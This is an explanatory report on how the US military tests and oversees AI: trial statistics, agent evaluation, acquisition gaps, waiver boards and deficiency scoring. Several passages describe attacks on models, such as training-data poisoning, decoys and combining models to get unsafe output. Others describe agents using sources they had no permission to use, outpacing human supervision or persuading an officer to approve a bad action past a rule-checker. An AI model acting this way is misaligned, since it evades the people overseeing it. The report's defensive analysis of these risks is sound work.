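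Accuracy can also be misleading when the target is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test images show a missile launcher. A model that never reports a launcher would be 99% accurate but useless. Testers therefore also measure recall, the share of real launchers that the model finds, and precision, the share of its launcher reports that are correct. Good scores on these measures may still not match performance in the field, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising the measures as testing goes on.

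### Integration, operators and realistic missions

CDAO advises engineers to add AI components to a system in small steps and test after each step, because faults are hard to trace when they add everything at once. For the drone, they might run the recogniser in a simulation, then on the drone's own computer with simulated camera images, then in a prototype aircraft. The drone's computer may be too small for the original model. If engineers compress the model to fit, it may make different mistakes, so testers have to evaluate the compressed version.

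Reliability also has to be tested differently. Testers can measure the average time between failures for a gun's motor, but software does not wear out. The recogniser may run for weeks without an error, then make hundreds in an afternoon because it has snowed.

CDAO's framework for tests with operators covers 13 concepts, including workload, usability and operators' knowledge of the system's limits. One of the most important is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on the system only as much as its performance justifies. Suppose the drone's alerts are correct 95% of the time over open fields and 60% over snow. If operators accept nine alerts in ten in both places, they trust the drone too much over snow. Testers can discover this only if they record the operators' decisions as well as the model's answers.

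CDAO wants typical users in these tests, not engineers or specially selected "golden" crews. It also recommends raising the workload, since operators who normally check every alert may stop when they are busy. CDAO found no ready-made measurements for two of the 13 concepts. One was how well a system explains its answers. The other was emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which appears when components or systems interact.

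In the operational test, a unit uses the system on realistic missions. The manual also requires survivability tests to include attacks on the AI itself. An enemy might corrupt the model's training data, disguise a vehicle so that the model misreads it, or send the model many queries to extract information.

Testers cannot try every situation, so they normally try a few and estimate what happens between them. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. For most machine-learning systems, no theory predicts where the sudden changes will be. A small difference in an image can reverse the system's answer, and failures may be scattered within normal conditions. DoD says standard test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than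 they are.

The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers use each result to choose the next trial. The automated tools for this need a trustworthy simulation. This kind of search can reveal dangerous failures that a random sample would miss, but it cannot show how often they will happen in use, because the testers chose trials likely to produce failures.

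### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the recogniser succeeds in all of 60 separate trials. Its true failure rate could still be almost 5%. By the usual convention, testers reject a failure rate if it would produce 60 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. A recogniser that fails 5% of the time would do so about 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60), so testers can reject rates of 5% or more. They cannot reject 3%, because a recogniser with that failure rate would still pass all 60 trials about 16% of the time.

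After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that testers cannot reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This 95% upper bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. To show that the recogniser fails less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4,700 in total. They should define failure before testing, because reclassifying one bad run can change the conclusion.

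Even one error in 1,000 may be too many. At that rate, a fleet of drones that assesses 10,000 vehicles a day would misjudge about ten of them.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but images from the same scene usually are not. If the recogniser identifies a tank in one frame, it will probably identify the same tank in the next. Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if results from the same scene are no more alike than results from different scenes, and 1 if all the images in a scene succeed or fail together. With *m* images per scene, *n* images carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

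If a test uses 3,000 images from 30 scenes, 100 per scene, with a correlation of 0.5 within each scene, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The images then provide as much information as about 59 independent ones. The table shows how much the testers would gain by spreading 3,000 images across more scenes.

| Scenes | Images per scene | Equivalent independent images | Upper bound if none fails |
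|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 59 | about 5% |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Taking more pictures of the same 30 scenes adds little evidence. Even a million would be worth fewer than 60 independent images. A contractor's report of "3,000 images without an error" could therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on where the images came from.

These figures are approximate, and the correlation is often uncertain. If no image fails, testers cannot estimate the correlation from the test and have to use earlier results or make a cautious assumption. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. An enemy who learns that the recogniser tends to fail on a certain camouflage net will use more of those nets, and a failure that was rare in testing could become common within weeks.

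### Updates and new theatres

Trials done before an update are evidence about a model that the troops no longer use. Retraining the recogniser to fix its errors with tractors may also change how it classifies tanks, because training adjusts parameters throughout the model. The manual warns that even repeating the training on the same data can produce a different model, because the process involves chance.

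Testers can easily rerun stored images on the new version, and under the manual they should automate such work as far as possible. But only another test with people can show how operators will respond to the new version. If it produces fewer alerts, for example, they may start paying attention to alerts again, or they may trust them too much. A programme that updates its model every month may therefore have recent scores for the model but old evidence about how the unit uses it.

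Stored images also become less useful if developers keep seeing the results and adjusting the model until it passes. After enough rounds, the model may perform better on those images than on the battlefield. The manual calls for an independent test set that grows over time, which should reduce this problem if testers keep the new images secret.

Test results may not hold in a new theatre, even if nobody changes the model. Buildings, vegetation and weather will differ from those in the training images, and the enemy's vehicles may differ too. A dirty lens can also reduce performance.

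The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the target is. Suppose the recogniser finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. In a test with 1,000 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, it produces 950 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 99% of the alerts are correct. In a region where only one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, 100,000 vehicles would include 100 launchers. The recogniser would correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 999 other vehicles, so fewer than 9% of the alerts would be correct, even though its error rates are the same as in the test. An operator who remembers the 99% from training could trust a false alert and approve an attack on the wrong vehicle.

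For these reasons, the manual requires a plan to monitor the system in service and identify changes that may call for more tests. Testers must also support tools that detect changes in the incoming data and let users go back to an earlier version or a safer mode.

### What changes with AI agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing", but there is little established practice for testing agents.

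*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. It extracts 240 testing practices from them and identifies eight assumptions that these practices make about the system being tested. It groups the assumptions into four clusters and concludes that AI agents weaken all eight.

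| Cluster | Established tests assume that ... | Agents weaken this because ... |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | testers can divide possible behaviour into types and sample each | agents combine actions in new ways |
| | testers know the inputs in advance | agents choose which sources to consult |
| | the set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed | agents may gain tools or helper agents after certification |
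| Stability | repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | each step affects the next, and memory may carry over |
| | evidence remains valid until someone declares a change | memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
| | the objective stays fixed | agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | tests of the parts help predict the whole | agents pass each other messages that nobody specified in advance |
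| Supervisability | an operator understands the system and can stop it in time | agents may work too fast, and on too many tasks, for a person to follow |

One of their scenarios shows how evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing. In it, an agent maintains a shared map of ships, aircraft and submarines for a group of warships. It combines reports from radar, underwater sensors and allies, decides which platforms to ask for more information, and retains what it has learned from one watch to the next.

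Suppose the agent concludes during the night that a faint radar contact is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over in the morning sees both the contact and the conclusion on the map, which does not show which was detected and which was inferred. The agent may also use its conclusion to decide where to look next. After a few weeks, its memory holds many such inferences that were not there when testers examined it. The software version has not changed, so under current practice nobody has a reason to test the agent again. The navy could freeze the memory to keep the agent as it was during testing, but this would make the agent much less useful.

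Repeated trials are also harder to interpret. An early error can affect every later step of a trial, and memory carried over from one trial can influence the next. As with images from the same scene, 60 runs may then provide far less evidence than 60 independent ones. Testers can reset the memory before each run, but then they aren't testing how the agent behaves after a month at sea.

Testing each agent separately is not enough when several work together, because models that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a military command system, so the figures may not apply to such systems.

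### Narrower claims that tests might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. A navy might claim, for example, that its agent is dependable for maintaining a map in a specified region, with specified sensors, and only as an adviser. Testers could then sample from those conditions. But a military planner cannot list an enemy's possible actions the way a car maker lists types of road and weather.

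Testers can also judge the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. An agent might produce a sensible map after consulting a source it had no permission to use. Reading thousands of records of these steps takes a long time, so some researchers use another language model as a judge. These judges are not yet dependable. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

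For the most serious actions, engineers can write rules that a separate program enforces. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from reassigning a warship without an officer's approval. The program checks each command before it takes effect and blocks any that break the rule. Tests can provide fairly strong evidence that this program works, because its task is much simpler than the agent's. The rule will not prevent a bad reassignment if the agent persuades an officer to approve it.

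Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies between runs by repeating a task many times from the same starting memory. Once the agent is fielded, they can give the same sample of live inputs to it and to a frozen copy of the version they approved. If the two behave more differently than normal variation would explain, the agent has probably changed enough to need another test.

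The study covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work and did not test any agents. They also did not assess how to restore effective human supervision, which they call the largest gap. Their argument about memory is still convincing, because an agent that learns during a mission must change in some way, but how much this matters in practice is unknown.

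### What the software-buying rules cover

Programmes are more likely to do all this testing if the acquisition rules make them plan for it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the rules for the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They took two imaginary programmes through the planning phase. One was for an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was for ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. By comparing the two, they could separate gaps specific to AI from vagueness that affects all software.

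The guidance was rated explicit, partial or absent on each of five concerns. Only testing was rated explicit, and that rating depended on CDAO's supplementary guidance. The core rules suit ordinary software, so an office that overlooks CDAO's advice might run each test once and assume the system will always give the same answer.

The other four ratings were partial:

- On data, the rules cover protection and legal rights, but set no minimum standard for recording where training data came from or how well people labelled it.
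- On cybersecurity, they do not clearly require a record linking each release to its data, model and settings. After a bad target recommendation, a team might be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault.
- On maintenance, they require monitoring but set no thresholds for detecting a decline or retraining the model.
- On human oversight, the department has published principles, but the pathway has no dedicated plan or review to check that operators can override the system.

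The flight planner had far fewer problems under the same rules, so the gaps seem to come largely from the AI. However, one author made all the ratings, and another analyst might have rated some differently. The study also covers only planning, and a capable programme office may do much more than the rules require.

It may also slightly understate the existing rules. The November 2025 list of documents that Lugo and Davis used does not include DOT&E's AI manual, which requires programme managers to define criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The manual leaves the thresholds to each programme, though, so the study's criticism about missing numbers still holds. The department also revised its general acquisition framework in April 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university.

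Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, where programmes would have to document their training data and state in advance what would make them retrain, retest or withdraw a model. This would add paperwork to a route designed for speed, but it would probably save time after a failure because investigators would know which model and data were involved.

### The case for continuous testing and its limits

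If test evidence goes out of date, one sensible response is to keep collecting more. Automated tests can check every new version within hours, and data from real missions include conditions that nobody thought to stage on a test range. The forces can also field a system in steps, perhaps to one unit at first, and stop if its performance falls. Congress gave them more freedom to work this way with its December 2025 exemption for some new software programmes.

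Frequent testing raises the chance that a bad version will pass. Suppose every version must complete 60 trials without a failure, and a contractor submits 20 versions that each fail in 5% of trials. Each has about a 4.6% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 61%. Testers can reduce this risk by requiring more trials or by counting earlier failures against a version that has barely changed.

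Once a system is in service, often nobody knows whether its outputs are correct. Software can detect that a drone's camera images have become darker or that the number of alerts has doubled, but someone has to check to establish that a vehicle marked as a tractor was really a launcher. Missed targets are especially hard to find because they give the operator no alert to investigate.

If 1% of the recogniser's answers are wrong, a reviewer has to check about 300 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. At 50 a week, that takes six weeks, and the unit may be relying on the system throughout. Some monitoring tools also update their baseline for normal behaviour as new data arrive, so they can miss a slow decline. Richard and colleagues recommend also comparing the system with a fixed reference.

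Continuous testing also requires programmes to keep test teams and equipment that they might otherwise have cut after fielding, as DoD notes in its guidebook. A programme office with a fixed budget may prefer to spend the money on new features. Some failures are too serious to discover in service. If an error could lead a unit to fire on its own side, testers have to look for it before the system reaches the troops, even if monitoring would eventually have caught it.

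## Who tests the AI that the US military is now fielding?

When AI is part of a major weapon, someone outside the buying chain must test it. No published rule generally requires this for the commercial language models that the Pentagon now offers to its three million staff. For systems between these two cases, whether independent testing is required depends more on how the Pentagon buys the system than on how much harm a mistake could do. In January 2026 the Pentagon also set up a board that can waive requirements not written into law, which include most AI-specific rules because they are department policy.

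### Responsibility by type of system

In this table, the buying chain means the programme office and the acquisition officials above it.

| Type of system | Who tests | Who approves | Must anyone outside the buying chain look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major weapons | Contractor and programme office, then the service test agency | Milestone decision authority | Yes. DOT&E approves the operational test plan and reports the results |
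| Middle-tier programmes | The same bodies, with a demonstration as the main operational test | The service's decision authority | The service test agency. DOT&E only if the programme is on its list |
| Autonomous weapons | Whoever tests other weapons bought by the same route | The usual authority, after two reviews by senior officials | Yes for the reviews, not always for the tests |
| Enterprise software | Mainly the programme office and its users | The programme's decision authority and a network security official | For security, yes. For performance, usually only if DOT&E covers the programme |
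| Commercial language models | The company, CDAO and the organisation using the model | A network security official and the organisation using it | No general requirement to test the answers independently |

Independent testing is best protected for major weapons because Congress wrote it into law, although DOT&E now supervises far fewer programmes than in 2024. Much new software has less protection, since under the exemption Congress passed in December 2025, DOT&E can demand the test data but cannot require a particular test.

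Enterprise software is software that an organisation uses across its offices, such as a tool that forecasts which truck parts will fail. Before it can run on a military network, an official must formally accept the security risk by granting an authorization to operate. The official mainly considers whether the tool could let an intruder in, so a tool that makes poor forecasts could still be authorized.

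The US military also uses AI to help write ordinary software. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved guidance on this that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

Commercial language models have the weakest testing requirements. The company tests a model before release, but usually for use by the general public, not for tasks like writing an intelligence summary. DOT&E's manual on testing AI doesn't yet apply to generative models. The contract largely determines what government testers can examine, and GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing terms to include. In a separate review, Air Force officials told GAO that they could learn too little about the data and algorithms in companies' proprietary models.

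### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The reconnaissance drone from earlier sections is not an autonomous weapon, but it would become one if the Army gave it a warhead and let it attack whatever its recogniser identified as a tank.

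Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the department had also created a working group to support these reviews.

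Two of the three reviewers in each review are therefore outside the buying chain, but they judge evidence that other people have collected. An autonomous weapon in a middle-tier programme could reach its second review without DOT&E having seen a test plan.

The directive has other limits. It does not require the reviews for some defensive weapons under human supervision, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it did not prohibit any particular weapon or cover science and technology work.

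Software that recommends targets to an officer also falls outside the definition, because the officer makes the final choice. But an officer who has to approve 100 recommendations in an hour may not be exercising much judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Some of the most consequential military AI would then need review, but the added work could overwhelm a process that depends on a few very senior people.

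In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September. The department had apparently not announced a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without publicity.

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. This makes it clearer who is responsible for them, but the manager is not an independent tester.

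### CDAO's new name and place

CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, both supplies AI tools and writes much of the guidance on testing AI. Until August 2025, it reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary when the office was set up, said this arrangement was meant to produce an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The department then put the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO (2025) announced that this would speed up the adoption of AI.

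Some analysts warned that the move could bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had allowed the office "to move much more quickly".

Mapes may well be right about speed, but the move put several conflicting jobs under one person. Michael now oversees the office that supplies AI, the office that guides developmental testing, and the board that can waive requirements. GAO suspected that a similar arrangement had contributed to some of the poor testing of the early 1980s. Even within CDAO, the Responsible AI Division had to arrange rigorous testing and monitoring while reducing regulatory barriers, its officials told GAO.

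It has also become harder to find out who is responsible for what. In November 2026 the office's website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who directed the Maven Smart System. A unit that gets a strange recommendation from Maven presumably has a contact for technical support, but Congress and outside experts have less information about who is responsible.

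### The 30-day goal and the waiver board

Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) on 9 January 2026. It requires CDAO to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that the forces can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to meet this deadline becomes a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy.

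Thirty days is very short for military testing. A service test agency normally sends its plan to DOT&E 30 days before an operational test starts. Automated tests take only hours, and CDAO could start sooner if companies gave it early access. Tests with operators are slower, and finding a single error by checking answers by hand can take weeks, by which time the next model may have arrived.

The strategy also launched seven "pace-setting projects". One, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial models at all classification levels. Another, Agent Network, covers work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it). The project leaders had six months to demonstrate a first version with users.

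Each month the leaders report on how quickly they deploy and update their systems. The strategy also requires measuring how much people use AI and how it affects missions. It doesn't specifically require error rates, so a project could look successful in these reports because many people use its tool, even if the tool is often wrong.

The waiver power belongs to a "Barrier Removal Board", which the under secretary for research and engineering had to establish. The board meets monthly, can waive "non-statutory requirements" and can refer other obstacles to more senior officials. The paragraph that creates it lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", though the specific sentence creating the board doesn't mention testing. Hegseth made the connection clearer in a speech, saying that barriers in areas including testing "are now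 treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The law requires operational tests of major weapons and gives DOT&E the right to approve the test plans, so the board cannot waive either. It could presumably waive many of the other testing requirements, such as the AI manual's requirements for an independent test set and a monitoring plan. DOT&E wrote that manual and is legally independent of the under secretary who runs the board. The strategy does not explain how the board's power to waive requirements relates to DOT&E's authority over testing.

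Some waivers would do little harm. For example, if the Navy has already checked a program's security, the Army may not need to repeat all the work. Waiving an independent test of software that recommends targets would be more serious. The strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions or send them to DOT&E, so outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of waiver it grants.

### What NSPM-11 says about assurance

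On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. Assurance is one of its four principles, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test and evaluate their AI and make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

In the memorandum's definitions, a system is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it keeps working under varied conditions, including some outside its intended use. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllability is people's ability to monitor and correct the system.

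The published text assigns testing to the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and others, without naming an office to do it. Neither DOT&E nor CDAO appears in the text.

The memorandum is more specific about test methods. It gave the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods to the White House. The NSA does not buy the services' weapons, so it could bring a useful outside view. But helping to write the methods doesn't mean the NSA will run the tests, and some of the methods may stay classified. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if there is money for one.

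Another of its provisions could help testers a great deal. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise a company could change a tested system overnight and make the test results out of date.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers the detection and repair of malfunctions, but its published text never uses the term again. A classified annex may use it.

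### GAO's review of ten AI projects

The best recent evidence on what military AI teams do in practice is GAO's October 2026 review. Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The ten cases included agentic AI and software that identifies targets, processes surveillance data or helps with tactical decisions.

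GAO compared the projects with the department's six "Responsible AI tenets" from 2021, which cover areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not binding in the way a department instruction is.

All ten respondents had taken at least one step towards governing their project, and nine had set up an oversight body or begun to. But four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. EconoTimes reported that six had identified risks in operational use and four had not.

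Several projects were at an early stage, which may explain why some teams had not yet planned their monitoring. But a team that identified no risks may not have looked very hard. GAO relied on what officials told it and did not test the systems, so the survey shows how teams managed their projects, not whether the AI worked.

Results from the ten cases cannot be generalized to the whole department, because GAO chose the cases rather than drawing them at random. They make up fewer than 3% of the 378 use cases the department had counted. Even in a random sample, four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey also predates the January strategy and NSPM-11, so it cannot show how either has affected testing.

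GAO's findings about CDAO itself do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because CDAO was busy with a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that the council might have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out how others organised their oversight. The Marine Corps separately reported that the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be.

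GAO recommended that the department create a charter for the council, setting out its responsibilities and how often it meets, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email but had not carried out either by 22 October 2026. GAO's earlier recommendation that CDAO set a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

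### The assessment that Congress ordered

Congress had already ordered a more systematic check in the defence act for fiscal 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, test procedures and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The team must also decide how thorough an assessment should be, depending on the risk of each use.

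| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, but the briefings need not be public. Neither Newsroom America's account of the office's new name in November 2026 nor Vincent's report on its leadership mentions the team, so it is unclear whether the department met the June deadline.

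The head of CDAO leads the team, which includes the under secretary for research and engineering and the services' acquisition chiefs. The law does not reserve a place for DOT&E or the service test agencies, though the Secretary can add them. Without them, the people who buy and supply AI would largely write the standards for judging it. They know the technology and what programmes can afford, but they also benefit if the standards are easy to meet.

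The law's definition of a major AI system also fits weapons poorly. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and be connected to an information system where a security breach would do serious damage. Maven probably qualifies, but a target recogniser on 40 drones with 120 operators would not, however dangerous its mistakes. It might still get a thorough test as part of a weapons programme, but that would again depend on how the department bought it.

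Section 1533 is law, so the waiver board cannot set it aside. But the department does not have to finish the first assessments until January 2028, and if it meets its 30-day goal, it could deploy and replace many models before then.

### The case for speed and the critics

"Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department's case for speed is strongest where a newer model is clearly better. If a new model makes half as many mistakes in translating intercepted messages, a six-month approval process leaves analysts with twice as many mistakes in the meantime. The strategy also relies on field experiments, in which operators report problems within days and developers correct them quickly. These experiments can reveal faults that no laboratory would find.

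Hegseth's strategy goes further and states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. The strategy gives no evidence for this comparison, and the answer surely varies with the task, because nobody can correct a strike on the wrong vehicle the way a clerk can correct a badly drafted email.

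Critics object to different parts of the policy. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. A former military official told Vincent that secrecy about the Super Intelligence Office could lead to the misuse of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano see the plan to put models such as Grok on classified networks as a change in who holds decision-making authority.

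Another dispute concerns the limits AI companies set on the use of their models. The strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful missions it may carry out. But a supplier may also know where its model is unreliable and limit its use for that reason. If the Pentagon removes such limits, it has a greater need for its own testers.

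The argument for speed also depends on the latest model being better at the job in question, but a model can improve on average and still get worse at one task. The department could deploy drafting tools within 30 days and hold back targeting software until it has been independently tested with a real unit. Section 1533 is closer to this approach because it ties the level of assessment to risk, whereas the January strategy sets the same 30-day goal for both.

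## How is an anomaly recorded, graded and closed?

When a military system misbehaves in a test, people must decide whether the event counts as an anomaly, how serious the fault is and when to close the case. In the US Air Force, testers make most of the early decisions and the programme office makes most of the later ones. The programme office therefore has little power to keep a fault out of the records, but it can help to lower its grade or close the report without a repair.

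Edwards Air Force Base's *Deficiency Reporting* (2026) sets out the procedure for test teams at the base, a large flight-test site in California. Suppose the reconnaissance drone goes there for developmental tests, and its recogniser labels a tractor in a snowy field as a missile launcher.

### From observation to report

The operator who sees the false alert may not know whether the recogniser, the camera or the test equipment caused it. The team can then open a watch item, which is a local record of an unconfirmed anomaly. (The Army first records such an event in a test incident report.) Engineers study the flight data and may fly over the same field again. If the fault could kill someone or cause major damage, the team must skip the watch item and report the fault at once.

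The team also keeps the evidence, which the Air Force calls an exhibit. If a fuel line leaks, the exhibit is the hose, which staff store separately so that nobody tampers with it or loses it. Photographs, video and copies of a computer's memory can also be exhibits. For the drone, the most useful exhibits would be the original images and a copy of the exact version of the recogniser.

A board of government testers decides whether to turn each watch item into a deficiency report or close it as "not a problem". The board should meet every week or two, and the squadron commander or test director usually chairs it. The contractor's engineers may attend and explain how the recogniser works, but they have no say in the decision.

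Any member of the test team can start a deficiency report. Testers can report that a system is not useful enough even if it meets the contract's specification. They should report a fault even if nobody expects to repair it, so that later programmes can learn from it. Before the report leaves the base, the government testers try to agree on its contents. A tester who still disagrees can add an objection, but this should not stop the report's release.

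Most teams at Edwards enter their reports in the Joint Deficiency Reporting System, an online database. A classified version accepts some reports up to the Secret level, and programmes above that level must make other arrangements. This probably makes faults in the most secret systems harder to compare with faults elsewhere. The main contractor's database may not serve as the official record of government tests.

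The team must telephone the programme office about the most serious faults within 24 hours and send the report within 48. It has ten working days to report lesser faults, but the count starts only when the testers have confirmed the fault. A watch item could therefore stay open for months, until the final board meeting of that phase of testing.

The Navy's service test agency, OPTEVFOR, involves the programme manager earlier. Under OPTEVFOR's *Test Reporting Handbook* (2021), testers write up each problem on its own sheet and share the drafts during the evaluation. The manager can start repairs and offer more information, but may not edit the sheets.

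### Which runs count?

Testers must decide which runs were valid before they calculate how often a system succeeds. The Navy gives this job to a scoring board, which checks whether the data suit an operational test and the measures in the test plan. The Army holds scoring conferences. A few of these rulings can change a result from fail to pass.

Suppose the drone must succeed in 95% of runs, and it misidentifies a vehicle in 8 of 100. Its 92% success rate is too low. The board then rules that five of the failed runs were "no test", meaning they don't count either way. The drone now passes with 92 successes in 95 runs, or 96.8%, without any change to the recogniser.

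Such a ruling is legitimate if something outside the system spoiled the run, such as a range camera failing to record the result or testers loading the wrong map. Scoring rules may also exclude failures caused by accidents, abuse of the equipment or a crew that ignored the manual. But the board should not discard a run because the weather was bad, the operator was tired or the decoys were unusually good, since troops will meet all of these in war. A promise to fix the fault soon is not a good reason either.

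Even a good reason for discarding a run can bias the result if the board applies it only to failures. Suppose a faulty transmitter on the range interfered with the drone's video during 50 of the 100 runs, including the five failures that the board discarded. The other 45 runs with interference were successes. If interference invalidates a run, the board should discard all 50.

| Ruling | Successes | Valid runs | Success rate |
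|---|---|---|---|
| Count every run | 92 | 100 | 92.0% |
| Discard five failures | 92 | 95 | 96.8% |
| Discard all runs with interference | 47 | 50 | 94.0% |

With all 50 runs discarded, the drone fails again. The interference may not have mattered much, since the recogniser failed in 10% of runs with it and 6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates are also uncertain. By the usual 95% convention, even 3 failures in 95 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 8%.

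The main safeguard is to write down, before the first run, what will count as a failure and what will make a run invalid. Without such rules, people who know the results can find reasons to discard the runs they dislike. The Army's verdict that the Sergeant York had passed, for example, rested on an analysis that left out some of the mock battles. No rules can cover every event, so a board will always need some judgement. It can limit bias by ruling on each run's validity before it learns the result, and by publishing the success rate with and without the excluded runs.

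Failures are harder to score when a system is repaired during the test. Some scoring rules have let a conference remove earlier failures if its members agree that a design change would have prevented them. This avoids penalising a programme for a fault it no longer has, but it replaces a test result with a prediction, so new runs with the repaired system are better evidence.

### Category 1 and Category 2

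Each deficiency report has a severity grade. At Edwards, a deficiency belongs in Category 1 if it could cause death, serious injury or serious illness, destroy or badly damage equipment, or leave a unit less ready for combat. Category 2 covers everything else, from poor workmanship to suggested improvements. Testers also assign an initial priority, which is "emergency" or "urgent" in Category 1 and "urgent" or "routine" in Category 2.

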